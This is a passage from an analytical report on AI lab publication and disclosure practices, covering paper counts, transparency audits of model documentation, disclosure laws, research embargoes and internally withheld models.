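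This ranking differs sharply from a count of papers, in which OpenAI came last and Huawei and Tencent ranked fourth and sixth. Anthropic was too new to appear in the publication data, although its Claude 2 model had the third-largest known training run. Citations per author matched the record of adoption more closely. DeepMind had 47 citations per author and Microsoft had 26. Most Chinese companies had far fewer than either, but SenseTime, which is known for computer vision, had 37.

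The adoption measure relied on published papers to identify innovations and on makers' descriptions of their models to check for those innovations. All ten models dated from before June 2023. Anyone repeating the exercise for the leading models of 2026 would mostly be unable to check which innovations they used, and would probably give the companies that still publish too much credit for progress. The 2023 result is best read as a record of a period when a handful of labs with few papers supplied much of what everyone else used and still told others how it worked.

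### China, the United States and the meaning of a lead

China has a large lead in AI papers, but Stanford HAI's figures show that the lead shrinks and then reverses as the measure becomes more selective.

| Measure | China | United States | China's figure divided by the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI publications, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | 2.4 |
| Share of citations to AI publications, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% | 1.6 |
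| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 | 0.9 |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 30 | 50 | 0.6 |

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* web page gives higher counts of notable models for 2025, with 59 American and 35 Chinese. The research group Epoch AI maintains the underlying list and keeps adding models after the year ends. The ratio of American to Chinese models is almost the same in both versions.

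Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that American and Chinese models have changed places at the top of capability rankings several times since early 2025, and that in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7%. China was therefore far ahead in papers, well behind in notable models and almost level in performance. Predicting which country had the strongest model from paper counts would have given the wrong answer, while the number of notable models would have suggested a much larger American lead.

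American secrecy can't explain much of China's lead in papers. Of the 258,000 publications in 2024, about 45,800 were Chinese and 18,800 were American, a gap of 27,000. If the five companies in the study by Strauss and colleagues had withheld nine of every ten results on generative AI, their 484 published papers a year would imply about 4,400 missing ones, or 16% of the gap. Companies of all kinds wrote about a quarter of American AI papers, or some 4,600. For secrecy to account for the entire gap, American companies would have had to withhold about 85% of their results while Chinese companies withheld none.

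The timing also indicates that most of China's lead in publication volume is real. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, tracked national shares of AI papers using fractional counting. China overtook the United States between 2005 and 2006, about ten years before OpenAI was founded. Its share rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025, while the combined share of the United States and the European Union fell from over 57% to under 25%.

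Hung suggests that secrecy may have contributed to the American decline. Deep-learning researchers with highly cited work have been especially likely to leave universities for technology companies, and their later research may not appear in OpenAlex. This plausibly explains part of the trend, which is all Hung claims. The missing research would affect the quality of American papers more than their number, since the people who left were among the most cited.

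Missing country data is a larger problem for national rankings than unpublished papers. About 101,000 of the publications in the AI Index for 2024 had no known country, nearly four times the gap in publications between China and the United States. Missing data also explains much of the difference between Hung's 36% for China and Stanford HAI's 17.8%. Hung's source leaves out papers without a known affiliation, about half of all AI publications, while Stanford HAI includes them in the total. Without these papers, China's share in the AI Index rises to 29% and the American share to 12%. The remaining difference probably comes from the year, the counting method and the definition of an AI paper.

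The same fault casts doubt on an apparent recent decline in American research. The United States' share of publications fell by three percentage points in 2024, the year the unknown share jumped, but its share of citations fell only from 13.0% to 12.6%. A real decline would probably have reduced the citation share more, though citations may take longer to respond.

The count of Chinese papers is also incomplete. The AI Index covers only publications in English, so it must miss research that Chinese authors published in Chinese. Cottier and colleagues write that much AI research at Chinese companies is never published in the academic venues that OpenAlex covers. They note that Tencent had received more patents since 2010 than Microsoft or Google. Correcting the rankings only for unpublished American research would bias them against China instead.

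Secrecy could affect counts of the most influential papers more than it affects national totals. The number of American papers in the top 100 fell by 12, from 58 in 2022 to 46 in 2024, while the number from companies alone fell by 13. The published totals don't show how many of these were the same papers, and some of the companies may not have been American. But if the best-known American labs withheld a dozen papers that would have reached the list, that would be enough to account for the whole American decline, though it would barely change a national total of 18,800.

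Other changes in the list are a reason not to read too much into it. Australia, for example, had two papers in the top 100 in 2023 and 14 in 2024. Each country receives full credit for a joint paper, so a few international collaborations can raise several countries' counts at once.

Counts of notable models are a useful check on paper counts, but the two measures are not independent. Epoch AI selects models partly for their performance and partly for their historical importance or citations, and the AI Index assigns a model to a country based on who wrote the paper that introduced it. A model with no paper and no named authors is harder to assign. The number of notable models also depends on how often a company releases new versions.

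Even with those limits, the companies rank very differently by notable models than by papers. OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic seven and Meta three. Microsoft, second among the five companies by number of papers, is not among the 20 organisations Stanford HAI lists. Anthropic, whose model led the performance ranking in March 2026, had the fewest papers of the five, and none in OpenAlex.

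### Topics the labs publish on

Strauss and colleagues estimate that safety and reliability make up 16% of the companies' published research and 12% of the universities'. Most of the corporate work is on alignment (making models behave as people intend) or on testing models before release, and papers on both subjects increased quickly over the period. The companies' advantage is greatest in citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities, but only Google DeepMind published more safety papers than the universities did.

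The definition of safety here is broad. Strauss and colleagues first searched for papers using terms that included "evaluation", "benchmarking" and "testing", then had a language model remove unsuitable papers and sort the rest into eight categories. The testing category includes papers that measure how well a model performs, which many readers would consider ordinary capabilities research.

The 16% figure also doesn't measure how much of the companies' research is on safety. If they were four times as likely to publish a safety result as any other result, the true share would be about 5%. There is no public estimate of the actual ratio.

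The mix of topics a lab appears to cover also depends on whether an analyst reads its publications or its website. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* found some form of the word "ethics" in 17.2% of OpenAI's publications and in 3.8% of the articles on its website. The three publications that used it most date from 2018, 2019 and 2020, and OpenAI wrote two of them with outside partners.

The ratio of academic to corporate papers varies widely among the more specific risks that Strauss and colleagues searched for. Over the whole sample, it was 2.3 to 1.

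| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

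The case that companies neglect the risks of everyday use is strongest for misinformation, medicine and finance. On factual and coding errors, which annoy paying customers, the companies published almost as much as the universities. The figures for persuasion and copyright are too small to show much. Although the companies published only nine medical papers and the universities 53, the companies' papers received more citations (1,239, compared with 880).

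Strauss and colleagues found only four papers in their sample on moderation and filtering, the systems that block harmful requests and answers. Companies run these systems in products with hundreds of millions of users and must test and improve them, so the shortage of papers is much more likely to mean that they publish only a small share of this work than that they do little of it. The same could be true of misinformation and medical use, where publishing evidence of harm might help people who are suing the company. Strauss and colleagues themselves describe this legal risk as a reason for secrecy, which weakens their argument that a shortage of papers shows a lack of interest.

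Topic counts can also produce spurious national trends. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* reports AI Index figures for papers at selected conferences on responsible AI, which covers subjects such as bias, interpretability and governance. The US count fell from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while China's rose from 322 to 812. CIW describes this as a structural shift in research focus. But halving in one year is fast for a change in what thousands of researchers study, and a change in the data seems at least as likely. Frontier labs publishing less could explain only a small part of the US drop. The five companies in the study by Strauss and colleagues produced about 73 safety papers a year, even without fractional counting, so if all of them had stopped publishing, more than 300 of the 394 missing papers would still be unexplained.

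Nobody has published a comparable count of papers by lab and year for the subjects that labs have most reason to protect, such as training data, architecture and reward design. The public record on the models themselves can also be misleading. Stanford HAI found that the largest reported parameter counts had stayed near one trillion for three years, while estimates of training compute continued to rise. The reported counts cover only models whose makers still publish their size, and Stanford HAI warns that they probably understate the real growth.

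## Audits of technical reports and other model documentation

A publication database records that a document exists, but someone has to read the document to find out whether it explains how the developer made the model. Auditors usually list the facts that a full account would contain, such as the number of parameters or the sources of the training text, and check each document against the list. This is necessary because a count of papers treats documents as equal even when they disclose different amounts, as with the reports on GPT-3 and GPT-4 that OpenAI published less than three years apart.

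### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3 in enough detail for another well-funded lab to attempt a copy. The model had 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. The paper gives the batch size, learning rate and attention pattern, and lists the main settings for seven smaller versions.

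"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, breaks down the model's training text. About 60% came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 22% from a second collection of web pages, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from Wikipedia. Filtering shrank the Common Crawl text from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. Brown and colleagues disclosed that a bug had left some test material in the training data and that retraining the model would have cost too much. The paper doesn't identify the book collections beyond calling them "internet-based". It does include an appendix on training compute, which the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token puts at about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

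OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers GPT-4's design and training in one paragraph. GPT-4 is a transformer that OpenAI trained on public and licensed data to predict text, then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI withheld further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

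The report does contain a research result. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from smaller models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. It fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the loss, C is training compute and a, b and c are constants. The chart of this result sets GPT-4's compute to 1, so readers can see that the prediction worked but can't work out how much compute OpenAI used. Other labs learned that such predictions were possible at this scale, which is worth knowing, but not how to build a training system that behaves so regularly.

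OpenAI's later documentation is more scattered. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the model series, describes a mix of system cards, launch posts and model pages for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the GPT-5 models. Publication databases rarely record these documents.

### Recent documents from four developers

The table below compares the two older reports with more recent documentation. The entry for Google's Gemini 2.5 relies on *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which checked the company's disclosures against a list of criteria. That entry is about a year older than the other recent ones.

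| Model | Parameters | Architecture | Amount of training text | Sources of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | Detailed | 300 billion tokens | Five collections, with proportions |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Withheld | "Transformer-style" | Withheld | Public and licensed data |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Withheld | No detailed description | Withheld | Meets 4 of 12 criteria |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | Not given | Not given | Not given | Broad categories |
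| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Not given | Not given | More than 10 trillion tokens | Common Crawl, otherwise broad categories |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | Detailed, with equations | 33 trillion tokens | Less than a page on building the dataset |

The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on the training data and a general paragraph on reinforcement learning. Elsewhere, OpenAI attributes improvements in Astra's alignment partly to the composition of its pre-training data and to grading during reinforcement learning. A research paper would normally explain such changes, but the training section doesn't describe them.

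The most useful figures on Astra appeared outside its system card, so an auditor who read only the card could miss them. The amount of training text comes from a form that European law requires. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said at launch that it had trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI training, at a site in Texas. The number of chips isn't enough to work out the training compute, which also depends on how long they ran and how efficiently.

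The length of Anthropic's documentation is a poor guide to how much it discloses. The company's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. In the card's table of contents, the section on training data and process and the one after it both start on page 12. In less than a page, Anthropic describes a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text generated by AI models). *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

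DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, published far more about its design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) devotes about nine pages to architecture, including how the signal passes from each layer of the network to the next. An earlier technique split this signal into several parallel streams and mixed them with a matrix at every layer, but training often became unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers. DeepSeek therefore required the matrix's entries to be non-negative and each row and column to add up to one, so that mixing can't amplify the signal. The report gives the equations and the number of steps (20) in the procedure that enforces this restriction, so another lab could copy the method.

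The report also outlines post-training, in which DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists could do. The report gives much less detail on data, and its section on building the dataset is less than a page long.

A plausible reason for this imbalance is that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect its architecture, so DeepSeek gives away little by describing it. The weights don't directly reveal which web pages the company kept or how it filtered them. DeepSeek also estimated that its best model was three to six months behind the leading ones on reasoning tests, so it may have had less to lose by publishing its methods.

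### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues run an annual audit of companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. The 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources and methods used to build a model ("upstream"), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use after release ("downstream"). Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, and their responses raised their scores by an average of almost ten points.

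The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The Index scored nine companies in both years. AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, fell slightly to 66, and the other eight changed as follows:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
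| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |

These eight companies' scores fell by about six points on average, compared with 17 for the Index as a whole. Most of the overall fall therefore came from a change in which companies the Index covered. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only about 22 points. Meta and Mistral account for the whole decline among the eight, and the other six companies' scores rose by about three points on average.

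The criteria changed as well. Of the 100 indicators, nine stayed the same, 55 were new and 36 were revised. Many became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025), a summary by the Index team, mentions both the fall and the new criteria. Wan and colleagues don't estimate how much of the fall the new criteria caused.

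The way the researchers gathered information also matters. In 2024 every company wrote its own report, and in doing so companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the reports that the researchers compiled scored about half as high as those written by companies. The researchers compiled the 2025 reports for Mistral and Anthropic, which had written their own the year before, so some of the decline in their scores may reflect less cooperation with the Index rather than less public information.

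Some companies became less transparent by any criteria. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named none in 2025. AI21 Labs reported training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP and a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens for one model, then disclosed neither figure for its next. The earlier Mistral model assessed had downloadable weights, but the later one did not. These examples are better evidence of growing secrecy than the fall in the average, though they don't show how common it is.

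A company's total score is also a poor guide to whether it publishes its methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 upstream points, so at least 43 of Anthropic's 46 points came from other subjects. Meta lost 29 points, only eight of them on upstream disclosures. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute for their final training run.

Google said it withheld compute figures because, together with the number of parameters, they "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach", especially if it also described its architecture and data. It added that reverse engineering could create security risks. Anthropic cited competition and intellectual property in a brief answer that it repeated for 27 indicators. These explanations are self-interested, but they suggest that the companies believe their unpublished methods are worth protecting, since a compute figure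 alone would hardly help a competitor if everything else about the model were ordinary.

### Llama 4's missing report

Meta published technical reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3, earlier models in its open-weight series, but none on Llama 4, its flagship model of 2025. Llama 4 therefore doesn't appear in a count of papers, although anyone can download its weights. Meta released a model card and disclosed that pre-training took 7.38 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. Outsiders can learn more about Llama 4's training compute from this disclosure than they can about GPT-4's from its full technical report.

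The public still lost useful information when Meta published no technical report. Wan and colleagues found that the company no longer disclosed the stages of training, the objective of each stage or the instructions it gave to people who created training data. Google eventually published a model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, but so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. A count for early 2025 would not have distinguished Google's late report from Meta's missing one.

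### Losses between successive models

An audit can keep its criteria constant by applying one list to several generations of a model. *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 pre-training indicators from the Index to 41 entries from 17 model families, counting versions that shared documentation as one entry. Of these entries, 27 were open-weight models whose makers released little else, and 14 came with substantial training code and data resources.

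The open-weight group met an average of 5.2 of the 24 criteria, and the more open group met 16.1. Part of the difference comes from how the groups were defined, because releasing code and data put a model in the more open group and also earned it points. Only two of the 41 entries met the criterion for training compute. Others gave partial figures, such as chip-hours, without enough detail to earn credit.

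Ten families had more than one generation, which allowed 24 comparisons between successive entries. The score fell in 11 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Across all 24, the later models lost credit on 38 indicators and gained it on 28.

A steady total score can hide losses because gains in other areas offset them. OLMo, a model series from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 17 in both its second and third generations. OLMo 3 gained credit for information about web crawling, the subjects its data covered and its hardware. It lost credit for training compute, the computing provider and the models it depended on. Anyone tracking training compute across OLMo models would have had to stop at OLMo 3.

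The score can rise while important details disappear. Llama 3.1 scored eight, up from six for Llama 2, mainly because Meta explained its data processing better. But it lost credit on the mix of languages and on whether Meta had trained on its users' data. The first Llama report named its data sources and gave the proportion of each, which neither later report did.

DeepSeek's score fell from six to three over six entries. The latest was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller model that shares a report with V4-Pro. Its three points are probably for disclosing the stages of training, their objectives and the amount of data, as almost every entry did. None of the 24 criteria covers architecture, so the nine pages on V4's design earned no points. The score shows that DeepSeek has become less open about data and compute, but it would be a misleading measure of everything the company publishes.

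Islam and Zaman warn that a lost point doesn't prove that a company chose to hide something. A developer may have used the same data as before without saying so, and older models have had longer to accumulate documentation. They used GPT-5.6 for the first round of coding and then checked every item themselves. The second checker could see the earlier decisions, so the audit has no independent measure of agreement.

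The sample probably understates the decline in disclosure. It leaves out closed models, including the main products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Models also normally needed a technical report to be included, and Llama 4 is absent. A developer that stops publishing reports therefore drops out of the audit instead of lowering the average.

### What the law requires

Companies make most of these disclosures voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. The European Union and California have gone furthest in requiring documents from the developers of leading models.

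| Requirement | Main contents | Who receives it | Does it describe methods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Architecture, parameters, training process, data and compute | EU and national authorities, on request | Yes |
| EU AI Act, information for customers | Abilities, limits and basic design | Companies that build products with the model | In outline |
| EU AI Act, training-data summary | Types, approximate amounts and broad sources of data | The public | Only some facts about data |
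| EU code of practice, safety reports | Risks and safeguards of the most capable models | EU AI Office, with summaries for the public in some cases | In outline |
| California's SB 53, published documents | Intended uses, risk assessments and safeguards | The public | No |
| California's SB 53, confidential reports | Safety incidents and risks from internal use | State emergency office | No |

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with penalties from 2 August 2026. Auditors could answer many of their questions from the technical documentation, but the authorities must keep it confidential. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. By the time Wan and colleagues finished their study, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed all of the code, and xAI had signed part. Meta, Alibaba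 and DeepSeek had not signed it. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing what they document, but doesn't require them to.

Companies must publish a summary of their training data whether or not they sign the code. The form for this summary has three boxes for the amount of text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI ticked the last box, which would be equally correct for a model trained on 11 trillion tokens or 100 trillion. The summary names only one large public dataset, Common Crawl.

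The summary contains facts that the system card's training section leaves out. OpenAI trained Astra partly on synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and on material that professionals wrote to represent real office work. It was still collecting some data on 6 August, four weeks before the model's release. But the form has no questions about architecture, training compute or reward design, and OpenAI volunteered nothing about them.

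California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish basic information with each new model, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. The law doesn't require developers to publish their training methods, and they may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish.

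## Accounts from inside the labs: publication rules, delays and unreleased models

Some of the best evidence about what labs withhold comes from people who have worked in them. In 2025, seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the company had made publishing research harder in order to keep its advantage in AI. They described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

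### Google DeepMind's embargo

Google DeepMind researchers now need several approvals to publish, and some papers have to wait six months, according to Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* says the embargo applies to work the company considers strategic, including research on generative AI. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* gives six months as the upper limit and says managers stopped some papers completely.

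Managers at Google DeepMind blocked some papers that contained sensitive information about Gemini and some that compared it unfavourably with competing models. They also blocked papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems, in some cases because they didn't want to appear hostile. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions OpenAI's models as one target of the blocked research.

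These choices also skew the results that readers see. Suppose researchers run ten fair comparisons between Gemini and a rival, and each model wins five. If managers block publication of four of Gemini's losses, readers see Gemini win five times out of six. Blocking papers on rivals' weaknesses also keeps safety research out of the public record, although a lab might seem to have little reason to keep such research secret.

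Xataka On quotes a current researcher who told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general ..." If Google had discovered the transformer under the newer rules, a history of AI based on published papers might have credited the idea to someone else, as happened with public-key cryptography.

Google DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research with academics, but acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily traces the change to 2023, when DeepMind merged with Google Brain, Google's other large AI lab. Gemini product teams now have more access to resources than research teams do.

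The scientists spoke anonymously, and some may have had a grievance. One called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and a few had left the company over the restrictions. But seven is a fairly large number of sources for such a story, and the company's acknowledgement supports the central point. Google DeepMind's paper count also fell between 2023 and 2024, which fits the story.

An embargo alone would cause only a temporary fall in the number of papers a lab publishes. If a lab began on 1 January to delay all its new papers by six months, it would publish only the first half of that year's work by the end of December. The following year it would again publish twelve months of work. Because Google DeepMind's embargo covers only some papers, its drop should be much smaller than half. A fall that lasted several years would more likely come from blocked papers, or from researchers moving to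 projects they can't write about.

There is some evidence that researchers have moved. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* describes a July 2026 Financial Times report that Google was overhauling DeepMind's research strategy and had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors within a year. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and more than two million researchers have used its second version. If those reassigned researchers now work on Gemini, the share of its research that Google discloses has probably fallen further without any new publication rule.

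There appears to be no comparable public account of the rules at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, but this doesn't mean Google DeepMind is the most secretive of the four. Its scientists may have complained because they were used to publishing freely, while people who joined a more secretive lab would have expected restrictions.

The evidence on the other companies mostly concerns safety documents. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing its system card. It also mentions criticism that Meta's safety report on Llama 4 was short and lacked detail. Late safety documents show that a company will release a product before explaining it, but they are weak evidence of how it treats research papers.

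### How long results stay inside a lab

Dated cases show the publication lag more directly than publication rules do. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes several in his 2026 post *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a first-hand date for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. A second Fortune article (2025) gives the dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

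| What became public late | Known or in use inside the lab | Public | Lag | Source of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's abilities | About August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months | Shlegeris |
| OpenAI's reasoning method worked | November 2023 at the latest | September 2024, with o1 | At least 10 months | Shlegeris |
| The same | Mid-2023 | September 2024, with o1 | About 14 months | Pachocki |
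| Compute-optimal scaling | Before DeepMind's paper | March 2022 | Unknown | Shlegeris |
| Test results for Claude Mythos | When Anthropic began using it internally | One month later | 1 month | Shlegeris |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card | Release of the model, March 2025 | Three weeks later | 3 weeks | Fortune |

The Gemini dates are the most reliable because anyone could see when Google released the model and when it published the six-page card. Shlegeris says GPT-4 was released about seven months after its pre-training ended, but cites no source.

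His figure for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, starts from a project called Q*, which he says existed by November 2023 at the latest. Pachocki dates the first convincing results to mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow. Pachocki was at OpenAI then, but he was writing three years later and offers no documents, and an early date makes OpenAI look better. Still, he mentions the date in passing in an essay about the dangers of AI, and his argument would be the same if the date were off by a few months.

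The lags for GPT-4 and o1 are hard to compare because they start at different stages. OpenAI had a trained base model seven months before it released GPT-4, whereas the mid-2023 result for o1 was an experiment that gave researchers confidence in a method they still had to turn into a product. GPT-4's lag would also be longer if it were measured from the first experiments that showed its design would work.

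Both lags ended when the public could see what each model did. OpenAI didn't explain how it had trained either model, so the lag for the methods continued after release. Other groups tried to replicate o1 without a full description.

The claim about compute-optimal scaling has the weakest support, but it concerns one of the most valuable results. A developer with a fixed amount of training compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In its 2022 paper on a model called Chinchilla, DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large and that the best balance was roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter.

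OpenAI trained GPT-3 on only 1.7 tokens per parameter. Under the Chinchilla rule, the same compute would instead be used to train a model less than a third as large, with about 51 billion parameters, on about a trillion tokens. That model would perform better and be much cheaper to run.

Shlegeris writes that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about this result before DeepMind published it. He doesn't give a source or say how much earlier they knew. If he is right, at least three labs had the result, but only DeepMind is credited with it in the publication record. The labs may also have used compute to make the same discovery several times, and such duplication lowers the returns to research effort.

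Labs can also misjudge which of their findings are secret. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew how to train reasoning models. A lab that makes this mistake doesn't know how much of its unpublished research its competitors already know.

### What inside information is worth

Shlegeris also tries to quantify the advantage of working at a lab. He imagines a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise learn over the next *n* months, and asks how large *n* must be for the ball to be as useful to him as a job at a frontier lab. His median guess is 2.5 months. He reports a similar median among the lab employees he asked, but this wasn't a formal survey, and he would like someone to do one.

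Shlegeris uses "useful" to mean useful for making AI go well. By that standard, the most valuable private information is about how labs train models to be safe. For example, outsiders know very little about how frontier labs do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. The next most valuable is early knowledge of what new models can do. He thinks this advantage has shrunk because competition now forces labs to release models soon after they finish training and testing them.

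He gives algorithms and architecture the least weight. He doubts that the leading labs have many large technical secrets, because open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones even though open-weight developers have less compute and worse data. He acknowledges that these developers probably trained their models partly on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation), so their methods may be further behind than their models' performance suggests.

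An employee also sees only part of the industry. Someone who joined Anthropic would learn little about OpenAI's secrets, and labs restrict information internally. Shlegeris estimates that becoming a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between a well-informed outsider and the company's chief executive.

Shlegeris talks to lab employees all the time and occasionally hears what seem to be leaks of important secrets, so what he knows includes rumours and conversations that never reach a database. The 2.5 months therefore don't measure publication lag. Someone who relied on published papers would be much further behind.

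His ranking is also nearly the opposite of what a measure of progress needs. A new way to halve training compute would be major algorithmic progress, but it might add almost nothing to his estimate. He thinks no publicly known architecture change since GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, is important for understanding alignment. He may well be right, but several of those changes made models cheaper or better.

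Even if the 2.5 months is treated as a lag, it would matter only in a fast-growing field. It would make a count of results about 5% too low if research grew by 30% a year, and 20% too low if research tripled every year. A six-month lag, as long as the longest embargo at Google DeepMind, would make the count 12% and 42% too low, respectively.

Shlegeris expects the insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term and then possibly grow. A lab whose AI systems greatly accelerated its research might pull so far ahead that it no longer needed to release its best model. Much more progress would also happen in the same two months.

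### Models that labs keep to themselves

Delaney and Acharya argue in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that labs increasingly have systems considerably more capable than anything the public can use. Their main example is that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had performed at gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. OpenAI did not plan to release that model for months.

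Labs have good reasons to wait before releasing a model, such as safety testing, but Delaney and Acharya are more concerned about a commercial reason. A model that speeds up AI research helps its owner most when competitors can't use it. Google's engineers, for example, had an internal coding assistant trained on the company's own data. Delaney and Acharya say the gap between internal and public models could widen and that labs may never release some important systems. They are arguing for stronger security against theft and more disclosure to the government, and they offer few measurements of the gap.

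This estimate differs from Shlegeris's because the two measure different things. A lab can be many months ahead in capability while outsiders' knowledge of its abilities is only a few weeks behind. For example, OpenAI announced its olympiad result long before it planned to release the model. People outside the company couldn't use the model, but they knew roughly what it could do, so the gap in information was smaller than the gap in capability. Claude Mythos is a similar case.

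They do disagree about the near future. Shlegeris thinks competition is pushing labs to release models sooner, while Delaney and Acharya think the value of AI for research is pushing labs to hold them back. Evidence from 2026 partly supports both views. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's report on its researchers' use of AI, shows training experiments on Astra-class models by 20 July 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, so the model had existed in some form for at least six weeks. That minimum is much shorter than GPT-4's seven months.

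Even a short period of exclusive access can be valuable. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote that Astra had probably been the company's "biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. In the post, quoted in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), he said his team had brought some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux was promoting a new product, and launching something six months early is different from making six months of research progress. But his account supports Delaney and Acharya's argument about incentives.

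Delaney and Acharya cite an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the length of the software tasks models could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a model held back for seven months could, when it was finished, handle tasks about twice as long as a typical public model could at the time. For a six-week delay, the tasks would be about 15% longer, and for a delay of 2.5 months, about 28% longer. These are rough figures that assume smooth progress, whereas a single new model can be a large jump.

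Labs also begin research well before they have a model to withhold. Benoit Shillings, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, told a conference that his team develops technology that Gemini will need between one month and one year later. Some of the team's results therefore stay inside the company for up to a year before they reach a product, and outsiders may not be able to identify them from the product.

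### Proofs from unreleased models

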